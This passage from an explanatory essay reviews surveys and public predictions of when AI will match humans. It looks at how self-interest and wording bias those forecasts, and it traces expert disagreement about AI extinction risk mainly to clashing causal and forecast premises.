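The groups are small, but they don't look alike. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) still repeats the mistaken finding nine years after the correction, as a reason to be cautious about forecasts.

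The people who had chosen to work on human-level AI expected it soonest. This could reflect enthusiasm, knowledge, or the fact that few people devote a career to something they expect to arrive after their death. AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* found stronger evidence of a bias in who speaks up. People who answered surveys gave dates roughly a decade later than similar people who volunteered predictions in public. About half of the surveys showed no clear difference, so the size of the gap is uncertain. If people with exciting opinions are more likely to announce them, the dates heard in public debate will be earlier than researchers typically expect.

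### What surveys of experts have found

AI Impacts has asked published AI researchers four times when there will be an even chance that machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people. The answer was 2061 in 2016, 2059 in 2022, 2047 in 2023 and 2042 in the latest survey, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). AI Impacts collected the latest answers in December 2024 and published the survey in September 2026. It emailed nearly 20,000 addresses and got replies from about 10 per cent. Staff at the leading AI companies were probably underrepresented because those companies now publish less research.

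All three revisions brought the date closer. Forecasters who had used all the evidence should be about as likely to move a date later as earlier, so this pattern suggests that the early survey forecasts were too cautious. But three revisions are very few, and the event hasn't happened.

The wording of the question affected the forecasts more than eight years of progress did. When the latest survey asked when machines would be able to automate every occupation, respondents gave even odds of it happening by 2098, 56 years later than their date for every task. The two dates should be close, since an occupation consists of tasks. Nobody knows why the answers differ so much. Pride may play a part, because it is easier to accept that machines could do a list of tasks than to picture one doing your whole job. The 2016 survey asked about truck drivers, shop assistants, surgeons and AI researchers,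 and the respondents, who were AI researchers themselves, expected machines to replace AI researchers last. They may have understood the difficulties of their own work better than those of surgery. Still, AI research is now among the work that AI companies are automating fastest.

The Forecasting Research Institute has asked its panel of AI experts to predict what the panel itself will later say about AI progress, which is slightly different from asking what will happen. If the experts keep raising their standards, as Hofstadter did with chess, they could deny that progress was rapid whatever the machines could do. The institute once reported a 23 per cent probability that AI would progress rapidly by 2030, when the average expert's guess was that 23 per cent of the panel would say it had. It corrected the wording after readers objected, according to a discussion of *Introducing LEAP*.

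The closer people are to building AI, the faster they expect it to progress. Portfolio reports that the public expected less progress than the experts on 71 per cent of the panel's questions. For example, the experts expected generative AI to assist with 18 per cent of American working hours by 2030, while the public's median estimate was 10 per cent. The people running AI companies expect much faster progress than the panel does. Gizmodo's *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight. The Average Expert Disagrees* quotes Amodei's forecast that by 2026 or 2027 AI would be broadly better than almost all humans at almost everything. Musk had predicted AI more intelligent than any single person by the end of 2025, and was certain that AI would go on to exceed the intelligence of all humans combined. Insiders' higher expectations could arise because they are fooling themselves, have seen unreleased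 models, or want to impress investors.

So far both sides have made mistakes. The date Musk gave for AI to surpass any single person passed without such a system, at least if the comparison covers everything a person can do. *2025 in AI predictions* checked public forecasts about 2025 from the preceding years and found that most overestimated progress, though people who make striking short-term forecasts tend to expect rapid progress. The institute concluded in *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research...* (2026) that recent benchmark results suggest the median expert on its panel is substantially underestimating progress. Benchmark results don't show whether AI would become humanity's successor, however, and neither group has a track record of predicting whether AI would take power.

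### Whether the two sides want different things

If self-regard explained the whole dispute, one might expect the sides to disagree mainly about what is good. Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, looked for the source of such disagreements in 493 episodes of Lex Fridman's podcast. They used language models to split the guests' statements about AI into conclusions and supporting premises, and to label each premise as a current fact, forecast, causal claim, definition or value judgement. They then paired optimistic conclusions about existential risk with pessimistic ones and traced each disagreement to its root, a clash of premises that would remain if the others were settled.

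| Kind of premise | Share of all premises | Share of root disagreements |
|---|---|---|
| Current facts | 38.6% | 19.0% |
| Causes | 28.6% | 40.1% |
| Forecasts | 10.7% | 25.7% |
| Values | 16.6% | 11.1% |

About two thirds of the root disagreements were about causes and forecasts. Fewer were about values than their share of the premises would suggest, and the rest were about definitions. For example, the AI researchers Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy both regard human extinction as unacceptable. LeCun thinks AI will improve gradually enough for safety measures to keep up, and that good AI systems can contain the damage from bad ones. Yampolskiy thinks that AI will eventually modify itself and that there would be no second chance.

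This is good evidence that better forecasts could narrow the argument over extinction. We can learn little from it about self-regard, because wishful thinking usually takes the form of a forecast. A man who can't bear the idea of being replaced will predict that machines will never replace him. Koçak and colleagues make no claim about why the guests argue as they do. Their finding also might not extend to successionism, since Shiller and Williams disagree about whether human survival matters for its own sake.

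### How much to discount a forecaster

Suppose someone starts out giving succession a 50 per cent chance, and then hears a respected researcher predict it. How far the prediction should change her mind depends on how likely he would have been to make it if it were false:

| Chance he predicts succession if it is coming | Chance he predicts it if it isn't | Her estimate afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 20% | 80% |
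| 80% | 60% | 57% |
| 80% | 80% | 50% |

In the bottom row, vanity or guilt has made the researcher equally likely to predict succession whether or not it is coming, so she learns nothing from his opinion and stays at 50 per cent. A successful debunking argument can return her to her original estimate, but she should go below it only if he is more likely to predict succession when it isn't coming. Likewise, if she learns that someone's pride would make him deny that machines could replace people whether or not it was true, she should ignore his denial, but not treat it as evidence that succession is coming.

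Questioning a forecaster's motives also undermines only the claims that readers take on trust. When Chalmers sets out premises, or Roodman publishes the data behind a growth curve, readers can check the reasoning without knowing anything about the author's character. Motives matter much more when a forecaster offers only his judgement. Armstrong and Sotala point out that experts judge best when they face similar problems repeatedly and quickly find out whether they were right. Succession would happen at most once, and nobody has had feedback on predicting it.

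Self-regard can bias predictions on both sides. Someone who trusts Sutton less because AI succession would make his life's work more important has the same reason to be wary of a professor who has built a career on thinking and is sure that no machine will ever think as well as a person.
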